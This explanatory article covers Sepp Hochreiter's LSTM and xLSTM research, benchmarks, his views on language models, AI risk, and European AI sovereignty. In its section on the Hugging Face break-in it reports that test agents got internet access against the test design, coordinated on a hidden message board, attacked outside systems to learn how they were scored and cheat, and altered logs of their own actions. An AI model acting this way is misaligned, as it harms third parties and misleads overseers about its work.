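# Sepp Hochreiter on AI hype, European AI sovereignty and regulation

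## Hochreiter's research, from LSTM to xLSTM

Josef "Sepp" Hochreiter, born in 1967, is a German computer scientist at Johannes Kepler University (JKU) in Linz, Austria, where he heads the machine learning institute and the LIT AI Lab. He is best known for Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and can retain information for a long time. He described the problem it solves in his 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, and he and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the network in 1997. He also co-founded NXAI, a Linz company that develops his newer research and in which he has a financial interest. In interviews, many of them in German, he argues that large language models (the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to predict the next piece of text) are overrated. He has himself worked for more than three decades on a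 rival way of building such models. He also argues that most fears of AI are unfounded, that Europe needs its own AI and that the EU's AI Act is badly drafted.

### The vanishing gradient and the LSTM cell

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time, combining each new item with a memory of fixed size, a list of numbers carried over from the previous step. Training runs the network over a sequence, measures the error, and works backwards to calculate how much each earlier step contributed to it. This backward signal, the gradient, determines how training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern its behaviour.

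Every step backwards multiplies the error signal by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, about 0.35 of the signal remains after 10 steps, about 0.005 after 50, and about 0.00003 after 100. If the relevant word came 100 steps earlier, almost none of the signal reaches it, and the network does not learn the connection. With a factor of 1.1, the signal instead grows nearly 14,000-fold over 100 steps, and training becomes unstable. The shrinking of the signal is called the vanishing gradient problem, which Hochreiter analysed in his 1991 thesis.

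The LSTM's answer is a memory cell with an internal path along which the factor can stay at 1. Maximilian Beck, Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, write the cell's update like this:

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · zₜ

hₜ = oₜ · ψ(cₜ)

Here cₜ is the content of the cell at step t, zₜ is the new content on offer, and hₜ is what the cell passes on to the rest of the network. The three other letters are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step:

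- The forget gate f multiplies the old content. At 1 the cell keeps everything, at 0 it starts empty.
- The input gate i sets how much of the new content enters.
- The output gate o sets how much of the content leaves the cell, after the function ψ has squeezed it into a limited range.

For example, a cell might hold the value 0.8 to mark the subject of a sentence as plural. If f stays at 1 and i at 0, the cell still holds 0.8 when the network reaches the verb a hundred words later.

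The same arrangement helps preserve the backward signal. Each step scales the old content only by f and adds it into the new content, so each step back along this path multiplies the signal only by f. After a hundred steps, the signal is intact if f is 1, and 37% of it remains if f is 0.99. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber called this loop the constant error carousel. Their original cell had no forget gate, so the factor was always 1. Felix Gers and colleagues added the gate in 2000 so that a cell could clear its contents.

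LSTMs then dominated text generation until 2017. Beck, Pöppel and colleagues write that LSTMs have also been used in DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, in flood-warning models and in a controller for the magnets of a fusion reactor.

### What transformers gained, and what it costs

In 2017 a team at Google published the transformer, now the architecture of most language models. It computes a query, a key and a value for each token (a word or part of a word). In an operation called attention, it compares the token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and blends their values according to how well their keys match the query, instead of keeping a running memory.

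The transformer has two advantages over the LSTM. An LSTM needs the result of step 99 before it can compute step 100, so it can't make full use of a graphics processor, which is built to do thousands of calculations at once. A transformer processes all positions of a training text in parallel, so the same hardware can handle far more text. A transformer also still has full access to the first word of a document when it reaches the thousandth, whereas a recurrent network has to carry that word through a memory shared with the rest of the document.

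The price shows when the text gets longer. With 1,000 tokens, comparing each one with itself and all its predecessors takes 500,500 comparisons. With 2,000 tokens it takes 2,001,000, about four times as many. The stored keys and values double. A recurrent network does twice the work on the doubled text and needs no extra memory. (The rest of a transformer also grows only in proportion to the text, so on short texts the difference hardly matters.)

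*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Allen Institute for AI, reports how much memory a single layer of a mid-sized model uses. At about 32,000 tokens, standard attention stores 512 mebibytes, and a version in which groups of queries share keys and values stores 128 mebibytes. The study's recurrent layer stores about 1 mebibyte at any sequence length.

### How xLSTM works

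The xLSTM, or extended LSTM, is the Linz group's attempt to scale the LSTM up to the size of modern language models. Beck is the first author of the 2024 paper and Hochreiter the last, as senior authors usually are. The German technology outlet heise included the promise of "better AI models from Europe" in the title of its launch report, *xLSTM*.

Beck, Pöppel and colleagues start from three weaknesses of the LSTM. It struggles to revise a stored value when something better comes along, each cell holds only a single number, and its steps have to run one after another. Exponential gates address the first. In the scalar variant, called sLSTM, the cell keeps a second running total, n, which adds up the weights of everything stored so far:

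cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · zₜ

nₜ = fₜ · nₜ₋₁ + iₜ

hₜ = oₜ · cₜ / nₜ

The input gate is now an exponential function and can rise far above 1. Suppose a cell holds the value 2 with weight 1, and a much better candidate arrives with value 7, opening the input gate to e⁵, about 148. The total c becomes roughly 1,041 and n roughly 149, so the cell's value is now 6.97, almost the same as the new item's. An ordinary LSTM could in principle do the same by closing its forget gate at the right moment, but it did so poorly when the group tested it on finding the closest match in a sequence. Exponentials quickly produce numbers too large for a computer to store, so another running value rescales the gates without changing the result.

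The matrix variant, mLSTM, replaces the single number by a square table of numbers. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) gives its update rule as:

Cₜ = fₜ · Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · vₜkₜᵀ

The term vₜkₜᵀ is a table formed by multiplying every entry of the value v by every entry of the key k. Multiplying the memory C by a query that resembles a key returns the matching value. In a small example with two-number keys, all gates at 1 and no rescaling, the memory stores the value (3, 5) under the key (1, 0), and (2, 8) under (0, 1). The query (1, 0) then returns exactly (3, 5). If a third value, (10, 0), is added under the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with both earlier keys, the same query returns (9, 5). The table can keep only as many keys fully separate as it has columns, and beyond that the retrieved values mix, whereas a transformer would add the third key and value to its list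 as a separate entry.

To make training parallel, the matrix variant also drops the LSTM's connections that feed each step's output back into the next step's gates. Without them, it does poorly on the parity task, which asks whether a sequence contains an even or odd number of ones. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the matrix variant alone scored 0.04, about the same as the transformer's 0.03, while the scalar variant scored 1.0. A claim about one xLSTM variant therefore may not hold for another.

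### Tests on language

The 2024 paper's main experiment trained models of four sizes, from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on 300 billion tokens each. It compared xLSTM with Llama, a transformer design from Meta; Mamba, a newer design with a fixed-size memory; and RWKV-4, another recurrent network. The comparison used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 9 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. At the largest size, xLSTM reached 8.89, Mamba 9.14, Llama 9.44 and RWKV-4 9.83. On six tasks of language understanding and common sense, xLSTM barely led Mamba, averaging 58.5% against 58.4%, while Llama averaged 57.0%.

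RWKV-4 was not the newest version of RWKV; the group had found a workable training setting for versions 5 and 6 only after the large runs had begun. A smaller experiment in the same paper shows more clearly where the progress came from. A plain stack of LSTM layers effectively failed, ending at a perplexity of 2,418. Placing the layers in the architecture that the LSTM's modern rivals share lowered it to 26. The Linz group's own inventions then roughly halved it, with exponential gates bringing it to 17.7 and the matrix memory to 13.5.

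A year later, in *xLSTM 7B*, Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2025) scaled the design to a practical size. Their model had 7 billion parameters, used only matrix cells, and was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens with 128 Nvidia H100 processors. On a single H100 serving one user, it generated text about 50% faster than Mamba models of similar size, and its speed did not fall as the preceding text grew. It also read long inputs about 70% faster than Codestral Mamba, a Mamba model from the French company Mistral. The average scores on a public set of six benchmarks show no similar advantage in quality.

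| Model | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | transformer | 0.379 |
| Zamba2-7B | recurrent layers plus attention | 0.336 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | recurrent | 0.290 |
| DCLM-7B | transformer | 0.282 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | transformer | 0.275 |
| xLSTM 7B | recurrent | 0.260 |
| Llama-2-7B | transformer | 0.241 |
| RWKV-v6-Finch-7B | recurrent | 0.230 |

Beck and colleagues call this mid-range and point out that several rivals had learned from much more data. That is a fair defence in the comparison with Qwen, but a weaker one with DCLM-7B, a transformer trained mainly on the same collection of web text as xLSTM 7B. All the rivals in the table date from 2023 and 2024, so the result shows where xLSTM 7B ranks among small models of that period, not how it compares with the strongest systems of 2026.

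Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) later made a better-controlled comparison in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*. Scaling laws describe how a model's prediction error falls as the computation used to train it rises. The group carried out 672 training runs, 292 with a Llama-2-style transformer and 380 with xLSTM. The models had from 80 million to 7 billion parameters and were trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. For the same number of FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), xLSTM had the lower error across the whole range. At their best sizes for a given amount of computation, both kinds of model fall close to the same line relating size to error, but xLSTM uses less computation to link tokens together and so can have more parameters. With an input of about 16,000 tokens, it also produced its first token 30–50% sooner than a transformer of equal size.

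Those runs are the best evidence for Hochreiter's position that recurrence is more efficient, but they have limits, most of which the group states in the paper. The group measured prediction error rather than performance on tasks, timed the models on only one processor, and compared them with an older transformer. Newer transformers use the more efficient attention described above, and many activate only some of their parameters for each token, a design the group left for later work.

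### Forecasting

xLSTM has its strongest results outside language. A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as electricity demand by the hour, and a forecasting model of the newer kind predicts series it never met in training. Auer, Podest and colleagues (2025), in *TiRex*, built such a model with only 35 million parameters, a two-hundredth of xLSTM 7B. They used scalar cells alone, and a version with matrix cells alone came out worst in their tests. Here an outside group offers some confirmation: *Chronicle* (2026), which introduces a competing model, counts TiRex among the leading forecasters on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark of 97 tasks.

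The successor handles several related series at once, along with facts known in advance, such as holidays. Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026) report in *TiRex-2* that it beats a version of Amazon's transformer Chronos-2 on GIFT-Eval. On a second benchmark, fev-bench, it beats Chronos-2 on half the tasks and every other rival on at least 65%. Chronos-2 scores 1.8 points higher overall and has 2.2 times as many active parameters. The fixed memory helps most clearly with data that arrives continuously, such as readings from a sensor on a machine. The group fed the model 32 million time steps of artificial data, about 4,000 times the longest stretch in its training. Its errors did not grow and the computation per update stayed constant, which matters more for such uses than a point or two on a benchmark.

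Even so, TiRex-2 combines recurrence with attention. It uses xLSTM along the time axis and attention across the different series. Removing the attention lowers its fev-bench score by 9.7 points, far more than any other change the group tried.

### Recall, and the turn to mixed models

Every model with a fixed-size memory is weak at exact recall. In 2024, Beck, Pöppel and colleagues tested this by having small models memorise up to 256 pairs of items and retrieve them. xLSTM did best among the designs without attention, though the researchers call transformers the gold standard on this task. The entire memory of xLSTM 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, takes up 134 megabytes, the space a similar transformer would need for 128 tokens. A version with additional training on long texts averaged 20% at 131,000 tokens on RULER, which tests retrieval of facts hidden in long texts. Beck and colleagues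 find this remarkable because that version had trained on texts of at most 32,000 tokens. It is remarkable as compression, but 20% is useless to someone who needs to find one clause in a long contract.

Most developers who have returned to recurrence therefore keep some attention. The cleanest test comes from Merrill and colleagues, who replaced three quarters of the layers in Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, with a recurrent type called Gated DeltaNet. This is a close relative of xLSTM's matrix memory and differs mainly by partly erasing what the memory holds under a key before writing the new value. The mixed model matched the transformer's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. On RULER, a long-text benchmark, it scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, against the transformer's 70.9. Part of that gap comes from a different way of adapting the model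 to long texts, but the mixed model still scored 76.9 with the transformer's method. So the loss of recall is a problem of purely recurrent models, and a few attention layers repair it.

It is much less certain that xLSTM is the best recurrent component for such a mixture. In *On Subquadratic Architectures*, Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026) compared it with Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet under matched conditions and found it ahead in nearly every test. On a programming benchmark with 64 attempts per problem, mixed models using xLSTM, with 400 million parameters, led by 1.4 points after 20 billion training tokens and by 0.9 after 100 billion. In forecasting, xLSTM led at every size from 1 to 40 million parameters but was roughly level with Mamba-2 at 80 million. Because its lead shrank with more data and at the largest size, these results are a weak basis for predictions about very large models.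 The study also comes from Hochreiter's own institute and NXAI.

Papers from outside Linz often leave xLSTM out of their comparisons. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compares its new design with a transformer, Mamba-2, Mamba-3, Gated DeltaNet and a variant by the Chinese company Moonshot, all with 1.3 billion parameters, but not with xLSTM. *M²RNN* (2026) uses Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet as its main baselines because models in commercial use already contain them, commonly with one attention layer in eight. The mixed models that Merrill and colleagues name include Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, which use forms of Gated DeltaNet, and Nvidia's Nemotron-H, which uses Mamba-2. Large developers have adopted the gated, fixed-size memory that Hochreiter has championed since the 1990s, but in versions that other groups designed and combined with the transformer's attention.

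## His view of language models, hype and danger

Only part of Hochreiter's criticism of language models is about the transformer. He also argues that chatbots lack logic and any knowledge of the world that words describe. This criticism applies to his own group's xLSTM language models too, because they also learn by predicting the next piece of text.

### Logic and world knowledge

He made the charge most plainly in remarks that the South Tyrolean news site stol.it published on the day his research programme, Bilateral AI, opened in Linz. The opening was on 26 February 2025, according to TU Wien CAIML, the AI centre of Vienna's technical university. He said AI systems are very good at the jobs they specialise in, such as writing text, driving or analysing medical images, and useless for anything else. He also said chatbots cannot think logically, have no "world knowledge" and have no sense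 that a tree exists in reality as well as in a string of letters.

His other example was a self-driving car that meets a plastic bag blowing across the road. To decide whether it can drive over the bag, he said, the car must know that something the wind can carry is not very solid. A human driver who sees the bag drift concludes this at once, even without having faced the situation before.

The bag is the better example because it implies that in an unfamiliar situation the system will fail to work out what follows from ordinary facts, which anyone can test. The tree example is weaker because no test of behaviour will settle whether a chatbot has a feeling that trees exist, and a chatbot without that feeling might still give good advice on pruning.

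He made a similar point two weeks earlier on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. According to the episode description in Metacast's *Sepp Hochreiter* (2025), he sees reasoning as a critical missing piece in current AI. His wording was milder by November 2025, when he wrote in the Wilhelm Exner Medal Foundation's *Abstracts for the Exner Lectures 2025* (2025) that language models are "powerful methods for knowledge representation" but have not fundamentally redefined the core of AI. This leaves open how well they can use the knowledge they store.

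### Bilateral AI and Broad AI

His remedy is to combine neural networks with symbolic AI. Neural networks, including chatbots, learn patterns from data, while symbolic AI uses explicit knowledge and rules of inference. In the plastic bag example, a network might recognise the object and its movement, and a symbolic component might then apply two rules: whatever the wind carries is light, and a car can safely drive over light things. The network can process messy images, which rules handle badly, and the rules cover cases that never appeared in the training data. The hard part is getting the two to exchange information reliably.

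Researchers from six Austrian institutions work on this in Bilateral AI. The project has 33 million euros for five years, with the Austrian Science Fund paying 60% and the institutions 40%, according to stol.it. If it receives a favourable review, it can run for ten years with a total of 70 million euros.

The goal is what Hochreiter calls Broad AI, a system with enough knowledge to adjust to new situations and make complex plans. The examples in the stol.it report are organising a trip and helping to renovate a house cheaply and ecologically. Broad AI would still fall short of human abilities. Matching them would take artificial general intelligence, which he considered a good way off. JKU's launch notice, *AI Made in Austria*, gives the aim as solving problems significantly better than ChatGPT does, and ChatGPT has improved a great deal since.

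### The evidence of late 2026

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in optimisation. The researcher Sophie Huiberts calls them the field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). One solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges always joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that in December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly.

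The Hirsch disproof and the main Poincaré result have both passed Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. A chatbot can produce text that merely sounds like reasoning, but that is not enough to pass Lean. Hochreiter's claim that language models cannot think logically is therefore wrong in any sense that bears on what they can do. One could still say that they only imitate reasoning, but the claim would then no longer predict any failure.

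He was speaking in early 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon, based mostly on software tasks, was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR found that it doubles about every 3.6 months and reaches up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

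Hochreiter's claim about world knowledge is harder to judge. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid robot on ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. A model with no usable knowledge of how bodies and objects behave could not have done that. But it failed in the other 39, and a car that misjudged plastic bags that often would be useless. Hochreiter's plastic bag example still illustrates a real weakness, but the best model now has some world knowledge and applies it unreliably.

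Hochreiter could reply that a network that writes proofs and a program that checks them by explicit rules together form a hybrid of neural and symbolic AI, which is what Bilateral AI set out to build. (This is an inference from his research programme, not a quotation.) Others have argued similarly. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) attributes the success of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, to its use of symbolic representations and proof checking. The proof checker, Lean, executed the network's reasoning steps and helped to generate good training data. A speaker at the World Science Festival went further and counted the ordinary software around language models, such as loops and Python interpreters, as symbolic AI.

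The researcher Andrew Lampinen thinks this gets intelligence backwards. In The Decoder's *AI math olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols*, he describes formal systems such as Lean as "tools we learn how to use", for both people and machines. On this view, a network that uses Lean is no more a hybrid than a mathematician who uses it.

The reply works well for AlphaProof, whose training depended on the checker. It works less well where Lean only certifies a finished proof, since the idea then came from the network. If a network with a Python interpreter counts as a hybrid, many commercial chatbots are already hybrids, so Hochreiter's criticism applies only to networks without such tools. In February 2025 he predicted that other countries would combine the two approaches, and hoped that years of preparation would give Austria a certain lead. Under this broad definition of a hybrid, American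 companies have produced the most striking results so far.

### The three phases of AI

Hochreiter sees language models as part of a broader pattern, in which technological revolutions pass through basic research, scaling up and industrialisation. The undated slides for his talk *Three Phases of Artificial Intelligence* illustrate this with the steam engine and the Haber-Bosch process, which made mass-produced fertiliser possible. In the slides, basic research on the steam engine runs from Hero's device in the first century to the machines of Papin and Savery in the late seventeenth. Newcomen's engine of 1712 is classed as scaling up, and Watt's engines as industrialisation. For the Haber-Bosch process, basic research lasts from 1784 to 1901, followed by scaling up with Fritz Haber's work of 1909 and industrialisation with Carl Bosch's of 1910.

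According to the November 2025 abstract, researchers try many methods at first, but during scaling most of the effort goes into one, which in AI was the transformer. In industry, methods become somewhat more varied again because different uses have different requirements. Hochreiter expects small specialised models to gain ground there. As he put it in February 2025, a model that runs a production line does not have to know all of Goethe or the Renaissance. It can therefore be much smaller, and a company without a giant data centre can afford to build it.

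His description of the third phase has shifted over time. I-Connect007 reported that in his Vienna lecture of 19 November 2025, his examples were predicting when machines need maintenance, forecasting energy use and checking quality in production. In an interview with Ertl on 2 August 2026, he described a forecasting model that helps warehouses store goods before they spoil and can predict train delays on Austria's western line (Ertl, 2026, *KI-Professor Hochreiter*). In a talk two weeks later, he described industrialisation as putting intelligence into machines and robots (abstract in Maier, 2026, *Recording available*). He argued that a robot needs a working memory of its present situation and an episodic memory of past ones, so that it can recognise a familiar context and adapt.

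These are also the things NXAI sells or hopes to sell, so the argument deserves extra scrutiny, though not dismissal. It holds up well in forecasting, as the small TiRex model shows, and a warehouse gains nothing from a forecasting model that can also generate text.

The scheme is much weaker as a general law. Two examples picked in hindsight cannot show that AI will follow the same course. Nor can they show when, since scaling and industrialisation were decades apart for the steam engine and a year apart for Haber-Bosch. Bosch's achievement was to turn a laboratory apparatus into a factory, which many people would call scaling up. General models are also competing with specialised ones in robotics, as the humanoid test shows. They may still prove too slow or too expensive for a machine that must react within milliseconds, and a small recurrent model has a real chance there.

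Hochreiter criticizes AI hype, but he also makes bold claims about his own work. Before publishing xLSTM, he told Analytics India Magazine that his group was "so much better than GPT", based on tests with smaller datasets. According to the 2025 abstract, xLSTM now beats transformers in many language tasks. His group's comparisons of prediction error support that claim, but its tests of exact recall do not.

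### The fears he rejects and the ones he shares

When Hochreiter received the Wilhelm Exner Medal in November 2025, he told business people "Don't be afraid!" and said AI is a tool like a hammer or a coffee machine (Wilhelm Exner Medal Foundation, *FEAR NOT! AI PIONEER SEPP HOCHREITER AWARDED THE WILHELM EXNER MEDAL*, 2025). He explained his reasons at more length in an interview with the Austrian business magazine trend (Judex, *KI-Forscher Hochreiter*, 2026). When asked, he said almost all the well-known fears of AI were unjustified. He wants rules, but only once people are familiar with the technology.

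Hochreiter sees no danger that AI will wipe out humanity. He argues that AI is a technology like the car or the computer, and that it is people who kill people. AI might make killing more efficient, he says, but it has no will of its own and does only what people have taught it. He adds that people can also raise a child to be a criminal, and that they are responsible in that case too. When Judex mentioned the drones in Ukraine, Hochreiter replied that the same technology helps farmers water and fertilise their wheat more precisely.

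Even if Hochreiter is right that AI has no will, it could still be dangerous. Unlike a hammer, an AI system can look for different ways to reach a goal people gave it. The usual worry about advanced AI is that such a system will take harmful steps because they help it reach that goal.

Hochreiter's comparison with a child can also support the opposite conclusion. He and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who is probably the best-known person warning about AI, both think that AI turns out the way people bring it up. Hochreiter takes this as a reason not to worry about AI, but it makes Hinton worry about the upbringing. News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* (2026) reports that in a lecture in Vienna in October 2026, Hinton called for carefully selected training data, for nurturing a sense of care in AI systems, and for regulation.

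Hochreiter expects AI to change jobs rather than eliminate them. He notes that people moved from pencil and paper to computers and are now starting to use AI on those computers. He concedes that some jobs may disappear but believes AI will create more than it removes, including work evaluating its results. He gives no figures, and the earlier tools he cites could not do the new jobs themselves, as AI might. He told Ertl that when NXAI arrives with a better model, employees fear that their employer will dismiss them or stop valuing them, so he tries to involve them in the project.

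He does share some fears. He told Judex that AI can shut people in a bubble, cut off from reality, by feeding them mainly information that suits their prejudices. He also says it can manipulate people and even influence elections, and he calls the monopoly of American and Chinese companies dangerous. Manipulation and monopoly fit his view that the danger comes from people, since somebody has to run the campaign or own the company. The bubble fits less well, because by his own account developers instruct chatbots to be friendly and always agree with the user, and this can make users lose touch with reality without anyone intending it.

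### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. AI agents in the test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. When Judex raised the case, Hochreiter called it a pure "PR-Gag" (publicity stunt). He compared it to OpenAI's earlier claim that a model was too dangerous to release, probably referring to GPT-2 in 2019.

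Hochreiter said that no AI had broken out by itself, because AI needs an instruction before it starts working. Somebody must also have given it internet access, which should not happen in a sealed test environment. If the instruction was to look for every possible way to reach a result, the system would list the ways, and a computer could carry them out with no information that the AI was supposed to be locked in. The outcome would have been different, he said, if the instruction had ruled certain things out.

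Some of this is right. OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 21 July that the models were instructed to pursue advanced attacks in the test, and that it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what they could do. The test also included a limited network connection for installing software. But the agents were not given direct internet access, as OpenAI explained in an update on 28 July; they obtained it themselves, against the design of the test.

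Trend published the interview on 25 August 2026, and its website gives 13 August as the article's creation date. The independent inquiry, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August, so Hochreiter could not have known its fuller findings. But OpenAI's July statements were already public, as was *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt*, a rebuttal of the publicity theory by the German blogger Weiß (2026), dated 28 July.

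METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Their main aim at Hugging Face seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

The agents' written reasoning contradicts Hochreiter's picture of a system that simply carries out its prompt. Agents repeatedly noted that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway. One of them, quoted in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), justified this with "task impossible, peers doing it". Another wrote that its instructions covered the test target, "not external HF" (Hugging Face). Some agents also altered parts of the records of their own actions, and METR found such changes in about 7%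 of the transcripts it examined. A clearer prohibition in the prompt might have helped, as he suggests, but these agents had already read their task as excluding the attack.

The publicity theory also fits badly with the order of events. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it with its own test. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed training runs for its most advanced models. The agents' efforts did not improve their test scores. A company might well try to benefit from such an incident afterwards, but it would hardly stage one in which another firm announces the damage first.

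METR's evidence has limits, though they don't make it likely that the break-in was staged. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company could remove confidential information from their report, but METR says that this removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly 400,000 dollars. The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. AI is thus already doing part of the work of evaluating AI results, which Hochreiter expects to be one of the new jobs.

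Ann Dooms, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, offers a more careful version of his scepticism. In a column published by the university, she objects to describing the incident in terms of AI "civilisations" and self-sacrifice. One can reject that language and still take the break-in seriously. One of the investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence in a personal capacity, calls it a major warning shot.

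OpenAI's explanation comes close to Hochreiter's principle that AI does only what people have taught it. Complex attempts to cheat became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, and training then reinforced them. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the July test. The agents may have been doing what training had taught them, although nobody at OpenAI had meant to teach them this.

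## His case for AI built in Europe

Hochreiter's case for European AI follows from his worry about monopoly. He told Judex in August 2026 that all the large language models are American- or Chinese-owned. He considers it worse that their owners also decide how knowledge is passed on. A chatbot has learned from internet texts written by Americans, he said, so it gives information from an American point of view, including American morals and cultural background. He believes Europe will lose all its cultural knowledge unless somebody feeds it into the models.

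### What chatbots take from their training texts

Part of this is measurable. ÖAW-ITA's *Ein nicht-englisches KI-Sprachmodell* (2024), a briefing for the Austrian parliament updated in November 2025, finds that the big models learn mostly from American English. Software that splits text into tokens for an English-centred model produces about 1.8 tokens per German word and 1.3 per English word. A German text therefore uses nearly 40% more tokens than an English one with the same number of words, and providers usually charge by the token. In one set of tests, the gap between a model's best and worst language ranged from 8% to almost 50%, and English always came first. Many tests in other languages are machine translations of English questions, so they miss local knowledge.

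The briefing also partly supports Hochreiter on culture. It says chatbots pick up American phrasing, ways of thinking and ethical guidelines from their training text, which may make people's communication more alike. A pull towards American habits is much less than losing everything. For the knowledge to disappear, people would have to stop consulting other sources, and chatbots would have to keep learning from texts that earlier chatbots had shaped. This could happen, but neither Hochreiter nor the briefing shows that it is happening.

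Hochreiter told Judex that Europe is too late to intervene and cannot tell American companies which data to use. He said it could at least preserve its culture well enough for people to check later what the books really said. But that requires a good archive, which Europe could create without building a language model.

A European model helps only if its makers train it on European texts. Hochreiter's company, NXAI, trained its language model xLSTM 7B mainly on DCLM, a collection of English-language web pages assembled by an American-led research group. By Hochreiter's own reasoning, this European model has therefore learned an American view of the world.

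### The grievance over LSTM

In an undated interview that seems to be from mid-2023, Hochreiter told Analytics India Magazine, "I published LSTM and didn't get one cent." He said nobody was interested at first, but then Google, Facebook and Amazon all adopted it. He had made a similar complaint in *AI-Pioneer Prof. Hochreiter Presented with the "Neural Networks Pioneer Award"*, a JKU interview about a 2021 prize. Amazon had just bought a technology developed at his university. He said Europe was doing well in research, but the Americans and Chinese were faster at putting results to use.

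Hochreiter kept xLSTM secret to see what he could make of it without publishing and to keep something in Europe. In the summer of 2023 he presented the idea to 25 industry representatives at a hotel on the Arlberg and asked for more than 100 million euros, according to Hannover Messe's *Millions for XLSTM* (2024). None wanted to write a blank cheque, but one worked for the Austrian Pierer group, which later invested. By February 2024 the Linz team was working on a product and a patent, and had to put off the research paper until spring.

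He has a point about the money. A patent filed in 1997 would normally have lasted until 2017, the year the transformer appeared, covering the period when technology companies used LSTMs most. Keeping a method secret is riskier, because outsiders can't test it or build on it. The rival design Mamba came out in December 2023, about five months before the xLSTM paper. That head start may help explain why large developers adopted Mamba's successor and not xLSTM, though they may have chosen it for technical reasons.

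### From challenging OpenAI to serving industry

In the same 2023 interview, Hochreiter said he wanted to "kick OpenAI from the supermarket" in language modelling, presumably meaning the market. That December he set up NXAI with Netural X, a firm that builds start-ups, and Pierer Digital Holding, which provided the first funding. JKU's *AI Made in Europe* announced that NXAI would create its own large language model. It described xLSTM as more accurate than all previous language models, and the university's rector promised "the inclusion of European values".

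In February 2024, Hochreiter and his team wanted to beat all known models in all categories and expected results from large datasets in June, according to Hannover Messe's summary of a podcast interview. brutkasten's *Hochreiter-Startup NXAI* cites an announcement that NXAI would raise 100 million dollars by the end of 2024. In November, Invest in Austria's *NXAI* (2024) put the target at 100 million euros by early 2025.

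By then NXAI's co-founder Albert Ortig was describing a less direct way to compete with OpenAI and Google. He said the new company from Linz was concentrating on industry, a niche that many large AI companies were unwilling or unable to serve.

Over ten months, Hochreiter's claims also narrowed from a comparison with all models to a comparison with recurrent ones. When NXAI released xLSTM 7B in December 2024, he called it the best large language model based on recurrent networks, as quoted in Hannover Messe's *A large language model from Europe for the world* (2024). That claim holds for speed but not for quality, since Falcon-Mamba had the higher benchmark score.

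NXAI's flagship is now TiRex, the small forecasting model, according to the company's Hugging Face page. NXAI offers models there that handle industrial data and can run on small devices. In Klein's *Sepp Hochreiter on building Europe's AI future*, Hochreiter says xLSTM models can process both human language and the language of machines, by which he means time series.

This was only a partial change of direction, because he had named European industry as his target in February 2024. It also makes business sense, since xLSTM has done best at forecasting. But it leaves a gap in his argument for sovereignty. Even if a warehouse uses a European forecasting model to reduce food waste, its employees can still get their history and moral advice from an American chatbot.

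### How open NXAI's language model is

Ortig spoke of an "open source strategy" for xLSTM. Software developers normally use "open source" for licences that let anyone use the software for any purpose, and the licence that NXAI (2024) published with xLSTM 7B is more restrictive. NXAI adapted it from Meta's licence for Llama 3. Researchers and smaller companies may use, change and share the model for free, but must display the words "Built with technology from NXAI" when they distribute it or a product that uses it. A company needs a separate commercial licence, which NXAI can refuse at its sole discretion, if its group has annual revenue above 100 million euros and it builds the model into a commercial product or service.

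The revenue rule is a sensible response to what happened with LSTM. Amazon would need NXAI's permission to build xLSTM 7B into a product. But the rule applies regardless of where a company is based, so the licence protects NXAI's income more than it protects Europe. A German carmaker would also need permission, while a small start-up in California would not.

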